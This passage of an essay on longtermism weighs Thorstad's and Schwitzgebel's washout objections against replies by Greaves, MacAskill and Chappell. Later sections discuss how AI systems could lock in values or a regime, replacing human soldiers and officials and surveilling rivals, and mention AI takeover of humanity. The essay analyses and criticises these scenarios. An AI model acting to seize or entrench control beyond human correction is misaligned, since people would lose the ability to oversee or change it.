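Thorstad draws on research on historical persistence. Studies found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. There are some apparent exceptions. The introduction of the plough may have affected norms about fertility and the division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade may have lowered trust and prosperity in the regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and that critics, including Morgan Kelly, have offered other explanations. He adds that these events also had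 short-term effects of comparable importance, such as the death or enslavement of millions of people in the slave trade.

The bombing studies are good evidence that large shocks can fade. The comparison with less heavily bombed areas matters more than the return to pre-war population, because a city that takes ten years to regain its old size may still be ten years behind where it would have been. But under the recipe, shocks would also fade in a world already in an attractor state. And a record of 50 years, or even several centuries, can't show whether a new kind of institution or technology could hold a state in place for a million years.

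The second factor is washing out, which Thorstad uses in a narrower sense than Greaves and MacAskill. They mean that expected effects shrink with time, whereas he means that possible good and bad effects cancel. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. With little evidence either way, Thorstad argues, one should start with roughly equal expectations of benefit and harm, and a weak forecast should hardly change them. In a model he borrows from the economists Gabaix and Laibson, one multiplies a forecast by

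D = 1/(1 + noise variance/prior variance)

If the noise variance is 99 times the prior variance, a forecast of 1,000 lives saved counts as 10. Thorstad thinks long-term forecasts are very noisy. Even forecasts over 20 to 30 years have a mixed record, and he knows of no studies of accuracy over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Adjusting for noise shrinks the predicted benefit without reversing its sign, so an option with a large enough apparent advantage would still win. How large it must be depends on the noise, which nobody has measured over such periods.

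His third factor is unawareness of options. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 can't choose that option, because nobody knows which children they are. Most donors choose among half a dozen well-known charities. Greaves and MacAskill answer that there may well be better options nobody has thought of, but that this doesn't count against the ones people know about.

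### Asteroids and the dilemma about risk

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that strong longtermism was true of the United States Congress's decision to fund the asteroid survey in the 1990s. Extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew what it could do. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, using a low estimate of 10^13 future lives. This figure appears to leave out the chance of an impact, which he gives as one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, roughly ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The concession therefore holds only if there are at least 10^14 future lives, which is still a low estimate by longtermist standards.

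Thorstad doubts that work on AI or pandemics is as well placed. If existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe gains little because another will probably follow, and if it is low, there is little risk to remove. The two-state formula makes this precise. Suppose extinction is permanent and the risk is a in every century. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by a, and survival brings 1/a further centuries on average. The expected gain is therefore one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%.

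The dilemma loses its force if the risk is high now and low later. If it is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century afterwards, removing this century's risk adds an expected 2,000 centuries to humanity's future. Many longtermists believe humanity is in such a "time of perils". Tarsney finds the idea plausible but speculative, since technology has kept creating dangers that nobody imagined a century earlier.

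Thorstad's other example is the AI developer OpenAI. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, put at least $30 million into it, hoping to make AI development safer. By late 2023 they had lost their seats on its board. Thorstad takes this to show that a large industry is hard to steer and that money meant to reduce a risk may increase it.

### How far one good option carries

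Greaves and MacAskill need only one option with large enough long-term benefits. Even if Thorstad shows that nearly all options lack them, that would not refute their argument, because someone who may spend money on anything can choose the exception. This reply is strong in Shivani's case, and the asteroid survey shows that such an option has existed. But Congress has already paid for that survey, and whether a good enough option exists today depends on the size of the future or on the contested estimates for AI and pandemics.

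The reply also doesn't cover people who can't move money freely. A transport minister can't spend the budget on AI safety, and someone choosing breakfast has no option comparable to a nuclear treaty. Greaves and Tarsney therefore distinguish two versions of longtermism. The minimal version holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards reducing existential risks from technology, for the sake of the far future. The expansive version holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future greatly, that far-future effects decide nearly every choice, and that this would remain true even if more than half the world's income already went to such work. They think the standard argument supports only the minimal version.

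Advocates of the expansive version can argue that even breakfast affects the far future, through a person's savings or productivity. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive, because it depends on how much better the best long-term spending is than bednets. Such faint effects probably don't matter if that spending is 10 or 100 times as good, but they might if it is ten billion times as good.

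The same margin determines how much the world should spend. In one illustration, Greaves and Tarsney assume that each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit, and that the world now spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk. The best share of income to spend is then below 1% if another dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much.

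The most important question for the attractor-state reply is how many kinds of action have lasting effects. Greaves and Tarsney find a few plausible candidates besides reducing existential risk. One is settling space sooner, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. They are much less sure about values and institutions. People have tried to change these for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and Greaves and Tarsney see no clear mechanism, like the one for extinction, that would make an improvement last. If that competition continues, both rates in the two-state formula stay high, because people will keep undoing good changes and trying to reverse bad ones.

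## Can locked-in values last? Schwitzgebel's objection and the answers to it

If people keep undoing one another's reforms, better values or institutions will last only if something prevents their reversal. Some longtermists think advanced AI could do this by holding a constitution or a ruler's goals in place for millions of years. But Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (*Utilitas*, 2025) that nobody has good grounds for thinking that anything they could do today would make the world noticeably better a billion or more years from now.

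### Infinite effects

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments is that, on a straightforward reading of current physics, the universe will last forever and random fluctuations will eventually produce new galaxies. Raising your hand now moves particles whose effects will one day reach those galaxies, so almost every act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. The act's total value is then a finite amount plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even if you give this cosmology only a 0.1% chance of being true, the act's expected value is still undefined.

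This problem applies to buying bednets as much as to detecting asteroids. In Schwitzgebel's example, we can't even compare giving a million dollars to charity with using the money to burn down a neighbour's house. Longtermists can answer it as others do, by counting only finitely many effects, such as those before the universe runs out of usable energy. Schwitzgebel thinks this concession weakens their position, because if ignorance justifies ignoring what happens after that point, it might justify an earlier cut-off as well.

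### Dolphins and nuclear war

He then argues that our ignorance begins well before a billion years from now. Longtermists tell a plausible story in which surviving the present dangers leads to a long and flourishing future. Schwitzgebel offers two stories he considers no less plausible that point the other way. Like the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, he balances opposing arguments so that readers will suspend judgement rather than act on his stories.

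In one story, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years, and the same fate would explain why we see no other technological civilisations. Let a year with humans and other thriving species be worth X, a year with thriving species but no humans X/100, and a year on a planet that humans have ruined X/200. If humans ruin the planet in 10,000 years, the next billion years are worth about 5 million X. If they stop having children now and leave the planet to dolphins and other animals, those years are worth 10 million X.

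This result holds only if humanity is almost certainly doomed. Staying would be better if humanity's expected survival time were more than about 5 million years, and a 0.5% chance of lasting the full billion years would be enough. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that there is also a chance that a gentler intelligent species, perhaps descended from dolphins or bonobos, would take our place and last longer than we would.

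In his paper for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived us. If no species did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. If these civilisations were as good as ours on average, he thinks preventing extinction might lose about 75% of its value but would still be worthwhile. On those odds, they would have to be at least a third better than ours for our extinction to be an improvement.

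Schwitzgebel's other story is about a nuclear war that leads humanity to take extinction seriously. The war has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If people survive, the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% a century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. But humanity would have to stay more cautious for about 5,000 years to make up for the initial 5% risk, so the story assumes a very persistent effect. Schwitzgebel could reply that longtermists can't dismiss it for that reason, because they believe in such effects themselves.

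Schwitzgebel's objection requires the chances of good and bad distant effects to balance almost perfectly. If a war were 50.1% likely to be bad for the distant future and 49.9% likely to be good, a longtermist could say that the enormous stakes made even this small difference decisive. Schwitzgebel therefore makes the stronger claim that we know so little about the effects of our actions in a billion years that those effects should not change our decisions at all.

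Greaves and MacAskill had answered several versions of this worry in 2021. Schwitzgebel can accept their point that work with a definite aim is more likely to succeed than to backfire. For example, he can agree that asteroid detection protects humanity from asteroids and still ask whether protecting humanity will make the world better a billion years from now.

Greaves and MacAskill also discuss the worry that we are overlooking something crucial. Longtermists in the Middle Ages, for example, might have spread Christianity by force because they had no idea what science would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill suggest adding a catch-all possibility to the calculation to cover everything nobody has thought of. They argue that it is still rational to act on the assessments one has. But the calculation then requires an estimate of how good or bad the catch-all would be under each option, and they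 don't explain how to make one.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge that the probabilities are arbitrary by working out what a doubter would have to believe. Suppose there are only 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would avert only 0.001% of such catastrophes. AI safety spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable. Some philosophers think that people with such thin evidence should use a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include figures this low, but they are less sure of that. These replies concern the size of the benefit and don't address the dolphin story's question of whether there is any benefit at all.

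The philosopher Richard Chappell addresses that question in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier blog post by Schwitzgebel. He finds it far-fetched that a nuclear war would make people wiser, when even the Covid-19 pandemic hadn't led to serious investment in preventing the next one. He proposes presuming that whatever increases humanity's wealth, knowledge and ability to solve problems is good for its future, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel answered in the comments that these abilities also increase the power to destroy, which is plausibly why extinction risk is higher in the 21st century than in the 17th. Chappell agreed that some technologies are dangerous but would assess these exceptions one by one.

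Chappell's presumption is a good reason to reject total cluelessness, but it gives less guidance about AI and engineered viruses, which are the kind of exception he has in mind.

### A billion years of compounding odds

Schwitzgebel argues that even if we can tell which actions make humanity more likely to survive, their expected effect a billion years from now would be negligible. For a donation to lead to extra happy lives that far in the future, a chain of events must connect the two, and the chain breaks if something undoes the result or would have produced it anyway. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it holds for a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000.

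He also tries much more generous figures. He supposes that if people get through the next 10,000 years, they have a 1% chance of nearly eliminating the risk of extinction and locking in good values, and that this arrangement then has only a 1% chance of failing per million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Multiplying by the 1% chance of reaching it gives the overall chance, about 1 in 2.3 million.

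The same figures still give a large expected value. An arrangement with a failure rate of 1% per million years lasts 100 million years on average, so a 1% chance of such an arrangement is worth a million years in expectation. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 10^14 lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. On their figures, AI safety then does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. Even if humanity has only a 13.3% chance of getting through the first 10,000 years, as in the nuclear-war story, AI safety does about 500 times as much good as bednets. Only 0.004% of the expected lives come after the billionth year.

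In a footnote to the version of the essay in Forethought's collection, MacAskill says that an action's effects wash out by time T if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to the value of any later time. Schwitzgebel argues that effects wash out by the billionth year, but the far future in Greaves and MacAskill's paper begins after about 100 years. One of their largest figures is 10^32 expected lives, which comes from a 0.01% chance that people settle the Milky Way and live there for ten trillion years. Ignoring everything after the first billion years would reduce this to about 10^28, still 10,000 times their main estimate.

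Schwitzgebel suspects that effects become too unpredictable to count at some earlier point, perhaps after 10,000, 1 million or 10 million years. If only the next 10,000 years counted and people stayed on Earth, there would be about 10^12 lives to come. Given Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, AI safety would then save one life per $100 and would be the only one of their three options to beat bednets. A 50% failure rate per century would justify a cut-off that early, but Schwitzgebel's more generous figures wouldn't. He supports work on AI risk and climate change for its likely benefits over the next thousand years.

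Nobody can be certain of the 50% rate either, and even a one-in-a-million credence in a failure rate of 0.01% per million years would raise the chance of lasting a billion years to nearly one in a million. Chappell makes a similar point about survival. He thinks humanity might become much safer if it spread to other stars or if a friendly AI watched over everyone, and that any non-trivial chance of this keeps the expected value astronomical. Schwitzgebel replied that a credence of about 1% in long-term survival might be reasonable, which would divide the stakes by only 100, but he later said he might withdraw this concession.

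Schwitzgebel could still argue, as Thorstad does, that probabilities should fall faster than the stakes rise. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra lives, and each tenfold increase in lives is a tenth as likely. Each step adds one expected life. If the chance of a trillion extra lives is instead one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase is a twentieth as likely as the last, all the steps together add only 0.0002 expected lives. In a 2023 draft of *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel compares the longtermist case to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over their money. A sensible victim believes the mugger less as the promised reward grows.

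This comparison fits an action that needs more luck for each increase in its effect. It fits preventing extinction less well, because a single event determines whether any later lives can exist. The number of those lives then depends on how long civilisation lasts and how large it grows.

### How AI could hold values in place

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that the failure rate could be extremely low. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. By lock-in they mean an event after which there is much less uncertainty about how some important feature of the future will turn out, even if the world keeps changing.

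A lasting institution first needs a detailed record of its goals. Written texts leave many questions open, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But people could store an AI system that understands a constitution and consult the system about each new case.

The record also has to survive without errors. Computers can keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Storing copies in many places protects the record from local disasters, but not from a flaw that all the copies share.

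The institution also has to keep acting on its goals. Human regimes depend on soldiers, officials and heirs who have their own aims. AI systems could replace all of them, so no human successor could change course and no human army could stage a coup. The systems' goals might shift as they learned, but the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them vote.

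Finally, the institution must be able to prevent any rival from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power. Energy sources that don't need sunlight would help it survive if an asteroid or volcano darkened the sky.

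They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that people can give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do, and keep those goals from drifting. They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up all growth and progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates cover whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely anyone is to bring it about.

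MacAskill builds on this work in his reply to the washing-out objection, adding that rulers could design their subjects to approve of the regime, which would then need little surveillance. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

He also argues that a regime could start with only a little stability. A world government that was secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. It would then have a 6% chance of lasting 27 periods, or more than a billion years. Under Schwitzgebel's 50% rate it would have practically no chance, because the danger per century never falls. The disagreement is largely about whether a regime can keep making itself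 more stable, and we can't settle that from history, because even ten periods would take 10,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history.

Schwitzgebel has two doubts about lock-in. A rigid system might fail when it faces a problem its designers didn't foresee. And if later generations are as creative and intelligent as longtermists hope, it seems unlikely that we could bind them to our values forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a cautious institution could avoid surprises by halting technological progress, and could prevent changes of mind by forbidding some kinds of philosophy. They admit that halting progress too early might leave the institution unable to escape Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

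These answers work much better for a tyranny than for a free society. A tyrant may be content with subjects who cannot think of objecting, but anyone who tried to preserve free inquiry this way would destroy it. Finnveden and his co-authors would prefer an institution that could change only in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote or moral reflection. It might protect those procedures for a very long time, but it couldn't guarantee that people would use them well.

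### Whether lock-in is close enough to influence

Even if lock-in is possible, it may be too far away for anyone to affect now. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for one AI milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so good at coding that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up the AI. The group's next update shortened its forecasts slightly further. The coding milestone concerns only software, and highly stable institutions might take longer because people would still have to develop AI with the right stabilising features.

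MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before that technology exists, if a regime has already reached escape velocity. Going by judgement rather than a model, he expects about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

He suggests that the founders of the United States may already have influenced the far future. If their country builds superintelligent AI first and uses it to enforce a liberal constitution, some of their values could last indefinitely. But nobody in 1787 could have foreseen this. The example shows how an effect might turn out to last, but it doesn't show that anyone had good reason to expect it beforehand.

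### Which outcome to aim for

People who want to influence lock-in must also know which outcome would be better. MacAskill observes that if AI replaced humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is judging one civilisation to be worse than another. He sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. A sceptic could consistently distrust both comparisons.

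Such judgements are easiest in extreme cases. MacAskill thinks that people who seize control of the world are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. We can expect such a person's permanent rule to be bad without knowing what the best future would be.

The value of preventing a permanent tyranny depends on what happens afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if the world has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. Suppose the chance of a permanent tyranny is 1% a century and no other outcome is stable. Preventing a tyranny now would delay it by 100 centuries on average. But if a good stable state were equally likely each century, the world would have an even chance of ending up in that state instead. Preventing the tyranny would then, in expectation, permanently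 gain half the difference in value between the two states.
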